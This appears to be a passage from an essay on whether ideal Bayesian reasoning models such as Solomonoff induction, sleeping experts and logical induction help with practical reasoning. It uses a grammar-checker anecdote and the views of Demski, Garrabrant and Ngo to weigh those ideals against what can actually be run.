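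One reader of *Against strong bayesianism* describes a large company's spelling and grammar checker that combined a prior with evidence. Its code was spread over many files, and nobody still knew that it worked this way. The reader recognised the pattern and noticed two exponents that differed for no good reason. The unequal values had looked better only because some of the training data was also in the test set. Fixing this improved the checker quite a bit. The exponents in the final version were equal, but they were not 1, the value the exact formula requires. Knowing the formula helped the reader find the problem, even though the best setting differed from the formula's.

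Demski and Garrabrant take a position between the two sides. They compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model is meant to explain something that also occurs in practical programs, not to be run. But they add that whatever makes a model impossible to run can also make it too unlike the thing it should explain. In their view, a reasoner inside the world faces several problems that an ideal reasoner outside it doesn't, so a good approximation to the ideal would not be enough.

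The objection doesn't apply to sleeping experts if the list is finite. The rule for combining 1,024 experts is itself a practical method, and researchers have used one of these algorithms to classify text. The rule's 10-bit limit comes from the same reasoning as dominance in Solomonoff induction, with a starting weight of 1/1,024 in place of 2^(−K(μ)). Someone who understood the proof for the ideal could therefore have found a usable method and guarantee, which is the kind of help defenders of ideals have in mind.

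Logical induction is more open to objection because, although its traders have to work within a reasonable time, the market that combines them may take much longer. The commenter on *Embedded World-Models* therefore counts it among the ideals that nobody can follow. Ngo at first thought, though with less confidence, that similar objections applied to it. He later saw it as a major step towards a formal account of science, partly because traders, like scientific theories, can specialise in one area and ignore the rest. His change of mind makes sense if the purpose is to understand how a scientific theory comes to be trusted. But someone deciding whether to include air resistance in a calculation still has to compare the size of the correction with the error they can accept.
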